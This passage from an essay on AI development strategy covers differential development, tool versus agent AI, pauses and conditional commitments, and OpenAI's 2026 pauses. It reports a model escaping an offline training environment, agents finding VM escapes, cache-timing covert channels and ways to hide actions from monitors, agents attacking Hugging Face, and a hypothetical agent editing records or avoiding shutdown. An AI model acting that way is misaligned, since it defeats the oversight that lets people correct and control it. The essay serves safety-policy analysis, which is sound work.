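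*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's answer, which is that he too wants a bargain. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves. He defends racing only if those attempts fail. This position is much narrower than capability-first development, and a company that relies on it must first try hard to reach an agreement. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has at least proposed legislation, and that the company has taken some steps toward it alone.

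Plan C also fails if the careful company has little or no lead. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) describes Anthropic's apparent plan as racing to the most capable AI it can control and then using its lead for alignment research. CA23, a pseudonymous writer, credits the company with one of the few complete plans anyone has laid out and thinks it has probably improved its competitors' safety practices. But he expects its lead to be less than a month. In Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause before deployment lasted between nine months and a little over a year. A company with a one-month lead that paused for that long would be overtaken well before the pause ended, unless its closest rivals had agreed to pause as well.

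## Building in a different order or at a set pace

Even a company with almost no lead can choose which systems to build first and how much freedom to give them, and it can support limits that also apply to its rivals.

### Protection before danger

In 2002, Bostrom suggested slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. He called this differential technological development. It doesn't require anyone to give up a technology forever. If a weapon and the defence against it will both arrive eventually, much of the harm depends on which arrives first. For example, Bostrom wanted defences against nanotechnology to be in place before many independent powers could build nanotechnology weapons.

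A protective project helps only if it brings the defence forward by more than it brings the danger forward. Suppose a dangerous AI ability is 48 months away and a good defence against it is 60 months away. Two research projects each bring the defence forward by 12 months, but also speed up AI in general.

| Project | Defence arrives | Dangerous ability arrives | Time without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
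| Neither | Month 60 | Month 48 | 12 months |
| First project, which brings the danger forward by 3 months | Month 48 | Month 45 | 3 months |
| Second project, which brings the danger forward by 15 months | Month 48 | Month 33 | 15 months |

Anyone who asked only whether a project improves defence would fund both, though the second makes things worse.

Such projects are often hard to tell apart in advance. In autumn 2026, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own research systems to find weaknesses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the exercise uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool in popular web software, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but hadn't released a new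 version. They have since released one. An attacker with similar agents could have found the same flaw, so the agents' skill was protective only because a defender used it first and reported the result.

The correlations that Ren and colleagues measured between safety scores and general capability are a partial test of which protective work needs funding. If a safety score rises with general capability, developers will improve it without special help, and money for protective work will probably do more good elsewhere.

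*The Alignment Trap* argues that even successful alignment work can be harmful, because research on controllable AI also speeds up the development of tools for controlling people. A dictator might hesitate to rely on an AI that could turn on him, and alignment research would remove that worry. This risk is a good reason to strengthen checks on whoever owns the AI, but a weaker reason to leave AI uncontrollable, since developers have already shown they will use models with known faults.

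In 2023, Buterin set out a version of differential development called d/acc, short for defensive acceleration. He wants to speed up technologies that let people protect themselves without giving anyone more power over them, such as air filters that stop the spread of disease and software with mathematical proofs of security. The approach works best against dangers that a cheap defence can stop. Defending against a superintelligent agent might require another one, which somebody would have to align first. As a fallback for this case, Buterin suggested in 2025 equipping industrial AI chips so that the world could cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

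Arguments about order can also favour building AI early. Bostrom pointed out in 2014 that a safe superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would not protect them from superintelligence. Suppose nanotechnology has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and superintelligence has a 20% chance:

Nanotechnology first: 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%

Superintelligence first: 20%

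But if people use the extra time to halve the risk from superintelligence, the total risk with nanotechnology first is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. The best order therefore depends on how much safety work people do in the meantime.

### Capable tools before capable agents

Developers can also make AI more capable without making it more autonomous. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building AI as a tool, like a map program that finds the best route but leaves the driving to a person.

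Eric Drexler developed a fuller version in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He observed that AI research consists of many separate tasks that software can automate, so AI could speed up its own development without any single system that has long-term goals. Drexler expected that a large collection of services, each doing a bounded job and then stopping, would match anything a superintelligent agent could do. In the hospital, one service would forecast demand, a second would compare suppliers and a third would draft orders for the pharmacist. None would be in charge of the shelves, so none would have a reason to alter the shortage records or avoid shutdown.

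The weak point is that the services are easy to connect. If the hospital adds a program that reads the forecast, places the order and adjusts the next order according to the result, the hospital again has an agent.

In *Keep The Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a legal ban on full AGI, which he defines as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would allow systems that lack at least one of these, such as smart, general systems that only answer questions, or expert systems in one field. He doesn't claim that such tools are safe in themselves, and compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

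Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, gave the standard objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued first that agents are worth more, because a tool has to wait for a person. Suppose a tool drafts 100 drug orders an hour, 1% of them bad, and a pharmacist can check only 20 but catches nine bad orders in ten:

With the pharmacist: 20 orders an hour, of which 20 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.02 are bad

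Without the pharmacist: 100 orders an hour, of which 1 is bad

Without the pharmacist, the hospital gets five times as many orders and fifty times as many bad ones. A manager who sees the total number of orders every day but learns about the bad ones only after an accident will be tempted to remove the pharmacist.

Gwern's second argument was that agents also learn better, because a system that can choose which experiment to run or which calculation to spend time on will reach better answers than one that passively receives data. The later success of reinforcement learning on long tasks supports this claim.

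However, competition favours agents only within the rules people set. The law requires prescriptions for some drugs, even though pharmacies could sell far more without them. Building tools instead of agents would also mean giving up some benefits, and Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, guesses that this trade-off will be harsher than Aguirre hopes.

### Scientist AI

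In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a system they call Scientist AI, which would be designed to understand the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories that explain the available data. Another would answer questions by weighing those theories, instead of relying on a single one, and report how uncertain its answers are. The system would treat what people write as evidence to explain. If a company claims that its drug is safe, Scientist AI should consider whether the company wrote this because the drug is safe or because it wants to sell it.

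Researchers could ask such a system for help with medicine or alignment. It could also serve as a guardrail for agents, estimating the chance that a proposed action will cause serious harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high. The limit would have to be very low for an agent that takes many actions. If the guardrail allows any action with up to a one-in-a-million chance of harm, an agent that takes 10 million actions a year could cause an expected ten harmful events a year. Keeping that expected number to 0.01 would require a limit of one in a billion, and nobody knows how to check whether a system's estimates are accurate at that level.

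A strong predictor is also easy to turn into an agent by using a program like AutoGPT, which repeatedly prompts it for the next step toward a goal. The predictor doesn't need a bad goal of its own, because the goal comes from the question. If the hospital asked which action would most reliably bring its recorded shortages to zero, an accurate answer might be to edit the database.

Scientist AI would still remove the danger of deception if it worked, since a system without goals has no reason to deceive the people who study it. The danger that people would turn it into an agent would remain, so its developers would have to control who can use it and for what.

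### The case against full autonomy

Two papers from 2025 argue for limiting autonomy itself. In one, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because the risk to people grows as they give up control. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code without being limited to what its developers anticipated.

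Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, describe three levels of AI autonomy. A level 1 system achieves objectives that people set, a level 2 system also adapts to changes in its environment, and a level 3 system can develop its own objectives. They count AI as fully autonomous if it is at level 3 and lacks responsible human oversight. They also oppose setting an end date for the ban on fully autonomous AI, because some of their reasons for it, such as AI's tendency to pick up human prejudice and deceit from its data, don't weaken with time.

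The two definitions set very different limits. Many coding agents of 2026 write and run their own programs, so they are at or near Mitchell's limit. But Adewumi's limit would miss much of what has gone wrong so far. The early versions of Mythos Preview that broke rules were apparently trying to finish a user's task, which is level 2 behaviour. Adewumi and colleagues do consider level 2 weapons without oversight dangerous enough to threaten humanity. The same reasoning applies to an agent with access to important computer networks, so a useful limit would have to depend on the agent's access as well as on who chose its goal.

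### Three factors in Carlsmith's account

A limit on autonomy gives people more time at a given level of capability, but if capability keeps rising, the limit gets harder to enforce. In his March 2026 essay, Carlsmith treats the pace of capability as one of three factors that safe development depends on:

- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given kind of development is.
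- Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

Measuring a danger helps a developer avoid it only if the developer can stop. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, wants people to "build the brakes" now so that they can slow down if stronger evidence of danger appears.

A single developer can restrain itself by using up its lead or by dropping out of the race. Limits on every developer need some authority to impose them, and Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that national governments could do this. A company would submit a safety case, a structured argument that its next step is safe, to a regulator that isn't itself in the race. Aviation already has regulators that certify aircraft but don't build them, and several manufacturers still compete. He thinks companies that might kill everyone should face at least as much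 scrutiny as airlines and nuclear plants.

Agreements between countries are harder to enforce, partly because better algorithms let a cheat do more with fewer chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate from 2024 that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. If the leader pauses completely and a secret project keeps improving its algorithms, the project catches up after:

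Time to catch up = halving time × log₂(1 / the project's share of the leader's computing power)

| Halving time | Project with 10% of the leader's computing power | Project with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| 8 months | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 14 months | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |

During a pause, algorithms might improve more slowly because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, or they might improve faster if AI does the research. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition that controls chips could probably prevent the most dangerous development for at least a few years, but may not be able to do so for several decades. He expects the first years to be the most valuable for alignment research anyway.

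A pause also needs a way to end. Carlsmith thinks a single pause followed by an unchanged race would be a poor design, and prefers repeated checks with a real chance of approval at each stage. A national regulator can keep a company's secrets, but no inspector is clearly neutral between rivals such as the United States and China. If inspectors need to see how an American system works, its methods may leak to China and from there into secret projects, which would shorten the time the agreement can last. The countries could instead share everything, which would end the leader's advantage, or refuse all approvals, which would keep anyone from benefiting from the safety research the pause was for.

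### How restraint can backfire

Carlsmith worries most about the concentration of power. A regulator that only permits or halts development doesn't have to control any AI. But at the international level, enforcement might end up with one joint project or one dominant country, and whoever ran it would also control the most powerful systems. Monitoring algorithms would increase this risk more than monitoring chips. Data centres are large and need a lot of electricity, while a research idea can be carried on a laptop, so a government would need extremely intrusive surveillance to be sure nobody was working on one.

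His other main worry is that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian countries. He criticises safety advocates for dismissing this, and doesn't think the danger of permanent authoritarian rule is small enough to ignore. Badly designed restraint might also provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer.

Restraint can also last too long. Carlsmith assumes that other threats, such as engineered pandemics, have about a 0.1% chance each year of destroying civilisation's future. If superintelligence would remove those threats and has only a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, even a pause that eliminated that risk would stop being worthwhile after about ten years. He therefore rejects the view that only a formal proof of safety should end a pause. But he thinks a pause of at least a few years is easily justified if the risk starts moderately high, because early safety work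 should reduce it by much more than 0.1 percentage points a year.

He also disagrees with people who want the field to give up technical alignment work and campaign only for a ban. If a ban fails or lasts only a few years, that work will matter a great deal.

*The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* argues that societies have delayed or given up a surprising variety of technologies, including strategically promising ones that people at the time thought nearly inevitable. People probably underestimate how often this happens, because undeployed technologies leave little for historians to study. This evidence is a reason to be slightly more hopeful about restraint, which some people consider too unlikely to plan for. The essay doesn't claim that restraint would be easy or wise for AGI.

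### Promises with a trigger

Until governments act, most restraint depends on conditional commitments, in which a developer promises to take certain precautions once its models reach a certain level of capability. Someone who expects dangerous AI in two years and someone who expects it in thirty can agree on these commitments, which specify what to do when a test detects it.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels that require safeguards. A model reaches the High level if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model reaches the Critical level if it could create unprecedented ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards during development as well.

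A developer that promises to pause under certain conditions usually writes the promise, runs the tests and judges the results itself. It has the strongest reason to break the promise when those conditions are met, because it then has its most capable model yet. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unsafe development in February 2026, having never publicly reached the point of halting under it. The change shows that outsiders can't rely much on a commitment the company can remove on its own. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

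These commitments have still affected what companies do. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI extended its strictest monitoring to all use of Astra with software tools after deciding on 7 August that the model might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities. Without a threshold set in advance, a company could have argued for weeks about whether the evidence was strong enough to act on.

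In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This earlier check improves on checks before release, because some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened inside companies. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make such documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, since each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

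### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the best available evidence of what a developer does during a pause. The first followed the Hugging Face incident in July and early signs that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run was still on hold when it announced this in August. It also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It later restored these abilities in a more limited form and reviewed individual jobs before letting them resume. It gave priority to safety and alignment work when moving jobs to more secure systems.

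The monitoring that OpenAI added uses software to examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass worrying cases to automated investigators. Help Net Security reports that staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule could be useful elsewhere because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, and OpenAI says the wider security work caused significant costs and delays.

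A second pause began on 20 September. By then, OpenAI had moved its frontier training to an "offline world", a stored copy of parts of the web where models can practise browsing. A model found a way out through an error in the system that translates web addresses. According to the company's account, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), teams of agents then searched its research environments for weaknesses. They found previously unknown software flaws, ways to escape from virtual machines, and hidden channels through which agents could communicate. One channel worked by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load.

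OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". That conclusion covers only access that was both easy and hidden, and the company also said that some weaknesses had let agents reach the live internet. Those weaknesses needed repair, but the monitors apparently offered a second line of defence.

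That second line also had gaps. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

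| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| What triggered it | The Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra | A model's escape from its offline training environment |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment, and risky research jobs | Training and internal use of the most capable models |
| How long | Two weeks, and longer for some work | 11 days |
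| What changed | Stronger isolation, fewer standing permissions, wider monitoring | Repairs to the flaws agents found, tighter network limits, continuous attack tests |

Nearly all of these changes improved control. Eleven days is long enough to repair a network and attack it again, but probably not to find out why a model looked for a way out or to train it not to. OpenAI seems to accept this, since it has kept frontier training offline. It says better safeguards could eventually justify wider access, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company hasn't said what those safeguards would be.

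The second pause also supports part of the case for capable systems. Powerful agents probably found flaws faster than people would have, and OpenAI has reserved computing power for them to keep looking. But the company already had those agents, so it could strengthen its defences while it paused training their successors.

### What an extra year would buy

These pauses responded to particular accidents. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in general. Amodei had dismissed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause as premature, and he still thinks it was. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports Amodei's view that studying alignment on 2023 models was like studying human psychology in bacteria. Amodei changed his mind about pace because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because of the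 attack on Hugging Face. He warned that within six to twelve months, more powerful misaligned agents might build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. They check whether it follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine its training as well as its finished models.
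2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent them from coordinating.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Evaluators address a weakness in the present system. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei concedes that the company still chooses what they include.

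He expects the main benefit to be time to study present models, which he considers a rich source of evidence about how to build AI well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his claim that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use the time to advance alignment.

How much developers would have to slow down depends on how close that level is. If it is T years away at present speed, gaining E extra years requires:

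New speed = T / (T + E)

| Time to the critical level at present speed | Speed that gains one year | Speed that gains two years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 33% of today's | 20% |
| 1 year | 50% | 33% |
| 2 years | 67% | 50% |
| 4 years | 80% | 67% |

OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total. Even if it made no progress on those days, it lost 7% of a year. Anthropic postponed its next flagship model by six weeks, or about 12% of a year. If Amodei is right that very dangerous agents could appear within a year, delaying them by another year would require at least halving the speed of progress, which is a far larger slowdown than either company has made.

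The benefit also depends on how fast the extra time reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, it is 16% after two years. To halve it in two years, alignment work would have to remove 29% of the remaining risk each year. That is possible if most of the danger comes from carelessness that developers know how to correct, but much less likely if they are missing a basic scientific idea.

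Amodei leans toward the first view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, including how carefully they train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this an "operational excellence" theory of alignment and objects that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that good safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but he doubts that they will do the same for superintelligence. If he is right, two years of careful work could still leave the problem of aligning superintelligence unsolved.

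Elon Musk, who runs xAI, backed Amodei but proposed a weaker version of the slowdown. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thinks research is unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not prevent incidents during internal testing, such as the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

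### Who gains from a slowdown

Amodei's essay revived the suspicion that Anthropic wants a slowdown for its own benefit. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions readers who took the essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's share offering. Alberto also quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". President Trump rejected a slowdown for nearly the opposite reason, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

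The suspicion is reasonable, since rules can protect large companies in at least two ways. Compliance often costs every company about the same amount, so a $50 million safety programme would take 0.1% of a $50 billion income but half of a $100 million one. A general slowdown also lengthens the time rivals need to catch up. If a rival is three months behind and both companies halve their speed, the rival needs six months to reach the leader's present position.

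Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, and he says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. Mowshowitz thinks this is only sometimes true. But a policy can be right even if a company profits from it, and much of the evidence for this one, including the attack on Hugging Face, doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic.

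A speed limit that applies only to systems above a certain level of capability can remove most of the leader's advantage, because smaller companies can keep moving at full speed until they reach that level. Such a rule would answer the charge of monopoly at home, but it would also let Chinese companies catch up if it applied to them on the same terms. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he wants tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips. He therefore doesn't want to offer the terms most likely to persuade Beijing that the proposal is sincere.
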